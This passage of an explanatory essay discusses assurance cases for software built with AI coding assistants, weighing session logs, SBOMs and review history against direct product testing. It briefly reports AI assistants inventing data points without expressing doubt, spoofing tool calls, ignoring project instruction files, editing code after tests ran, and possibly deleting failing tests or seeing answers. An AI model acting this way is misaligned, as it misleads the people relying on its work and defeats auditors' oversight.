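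For the same reason, they recommend that a script save the session log automatically before each commit. They also suggest saving space by keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Lossless compression is harmless, but a simplified log could lack a command that an auditor needs six months later.

In one case, the assistant left a term out of an equation, repeating an omission in the published paper, and the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped in the material. The team found the error through human review and extensive testing, and Bhave and colleagues say automated checks alone did not catch it. In another case, the assistant had to read data points off a published graph and invented some of them without expressing any doubt. A person eventually extracted the data by hand.

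This is a small demonstration by the people who designed the rules. It has no comparison group, so it does not show how many errors the rules prevented, but it gives two clear examples of an assistant producing wrong results while its work was well documented.

### An assurance case for the CSV import

Safety assessors often ask for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is necessary because the same evidence can support one claim and be irrelevant to another. For example, an SBOM is good evidence that release 1.8.0 contains package A, but not that package A is safe.

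Suppose the team claims that release 1.8.0 is acceptable for importing customers' spreadsheets and supports the claim with its session log, build receipt, SBOM and review history. The argument would need four premises:

1. The records are authentic.
2. The records are complete.
3. The records show that the team followed the required process.
4. The required process yields acceptable software.

If all four are true, the claim follows. The table lists the best evidence for each.

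| Premise | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Authentic | Signatures with a key that the assistant cannot reach; hashes stored outside the team's control |
| Complete | Matching records from a package registry, a sandbox or the site that hosts the project |
| Process followed | Review history, build receipt, session log and the results of the release gate |
| Process yields acceptable software | Tests, analysis or proof applied to the release itself |

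### Are the records authentic and complete?

Signatures make authenticity the easiest premise to support, but an authentic log can still contain false information, such as the spoofed tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts.

Completeness is harder, and the auditor needs a second record for comparison, as METR had with the agents' message board. Suppose the auditor finds all of 100 random requests from a package registry's records in the team's session logs. If a share p of the requests were missing from the logs, the chance of drawing 100 without finding a gap would be:

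(1 − p)^100

This falls to about 5% when p is 0.03, so the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the requests are missing. The test doesn't cover commands that never contacted the registry.

How complete the records have to be depends on the claim. One reliable test result for commit 9c41… is enough to show that the tests passed on that commit, even if the log is missing an hour of unrelated work. Showing that the assistant never ran a command outside the sandbox requires a record of every command, because any gap could hide an exception. This makes it much harder to use session logs to support claims that something never happened.

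### Did the team follow the required process?

An assessor can answer this only if the team wrote down its process beforehand. If the rules for the CSV service require all tests to pass on the final code, the records show that the team broke those rules, because the assistant edited the import function after the tests. The argument fails at that point even if the edit was correct.

A written rule is weak evidence that anyone followed it. Bhave and colleagues' AI assistants overlooked instructions in a file that the project gave them at the start of the session. Kainan and Hershman add that a session that never loaded the rules can produce a commit that looks the same as one from a session that did. Results from checks run outside the assistant's control are better evidence.

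Some records show that a step was done but not how well. For example, review history can show that an independent colleague approved the import after an hour, even if the colleague spent little of that hour reviewing it. The assessor could ask for the reviewer's comments, or insert a few known faults into other changes and see whether reviewers notice them.

### Does the process yield acceptable software?

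Even perfect records of the CSV import can't support the last premise, because they describe how the team made one release, not how often that process produces good software. For that, the team could look at its past results. If 190 of its last 200 releases had no serious flaw in their first year, an assessor might expect about 95% of similar releases to be sound, but would not know whether release 1.8.0 was one of them. The figure would become less reliable whenever the team changed its assistant or took on a different kind of work.

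Evidence about the product is more direct. The team could test the import function with ordinary and malformed files, check its code for known types of error with an analysis program, or prove mathematically that the parser has a certain property.

Each method has limits. If the team tries 1,000 random malformed files without a crash, the calculation used for the missing requests gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the crash rate for files of that kind. That limit does not apply to files chosen by an attacker, because they are not random. An analysis program can search all the code for certain errors, but it may raise false alarms and miss errors of other types. A proof that the parser never reads past the end of a file covers every possible file, but it does not show that the parser handles semicolons correctly unless the team included that in the property to be proved.

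Product evidence can also look stronger than it is. In the nuclear study's first case, the initial simulation differed from the measurements by 23.1% on the researchers' measure of error. After the team tuned the simulation's parameters to those measurements, the error fell to 9.2%. Such tuning should reduce the error somewhat, so an accurate prediction of measurements the team had not used would have been better evidence.

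The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. A parser that rejects one unusual file in a thousand may be good enough for a list of newsletter subscribers but not for hospital records. The team needs to state the use and the acceptable error rate before testing, or it may be tempted to adjust them to fit the results.

### Process evidence or product evidence?

Critics of process evidence argue that companies can produce the right documents without making their software any safer. OMB gave a similar reason for withdrawing the old US policy, which it said put compliance ahead of real investment in security. One industry commentator in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* complained of "compliance-by-paperwork" and recommended penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. If they succeed, the system has a problem regardless of its paperwork.

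The nuclear study gives the critics some support. People noticed the missing term in the equation because they examined and tested the result. The session log could help people explain the mistake afterwards, but storing it did not correct the simulation.

Supporters of process evidence reply that nobody can test everything. If a malicious developer adds a secret password to the CSV service, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it, because the testers don't know what to type. An independent review of every change is more likely to find it, and a trustworthy build receipt makes it harder to add the password after the review. OMB also still sees a role for process evidence. In its memo, it tells agencies to check suppliers' security using principles of secure development.

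The Cyber Resilience Act calls for both kinds of evidence. The technical documentation must include test reports and information about production processes. In one form of assessment, a notified body examines the product's design and tests samples of its critical parts. In another, it approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system. The two forms overlap, since the first also covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities and the second requires the manufacturer to test its products. Manufacturers of ordinary products can do the assessment themselves, so a declaration of compliance does not always mean that an outsider checked the product.

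The best argument for process records is that they can make product evidence credible. A report that 500 tests passed is weak evidence if nobody knows which version they ran on, or whether the assistant deleted the tests that failed. The assistant may also have seen the answers, as sometimes happened in Bühler and colleagues' experiment. Bhave and colleagues warn that if similar models write both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding may appear in both. An auditor can use a session log to spot signs of these problems.

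But an auditor can often rerun the tests instead of relying on the record. Rerunning the CSV service's tests on the released file would probably take a few minutes, and a fresh result is better than a saved one. To check how good the tests are, whoever wrote them, the auditor can introduce several faults into the import function and count how many the tests detect.

Process records are harder to replace when the work is expensive or impossible to repeat. A company is unlikely to pay to repeat last spring's penetration test because an auditor doubts the report, so the auditor would need records of who did the test, which release they attacked and what they were allowed to try. Similarly, a second reviewer can read the CSV import code today, but only the original records can show whether anyone read it before customers started uploading files.
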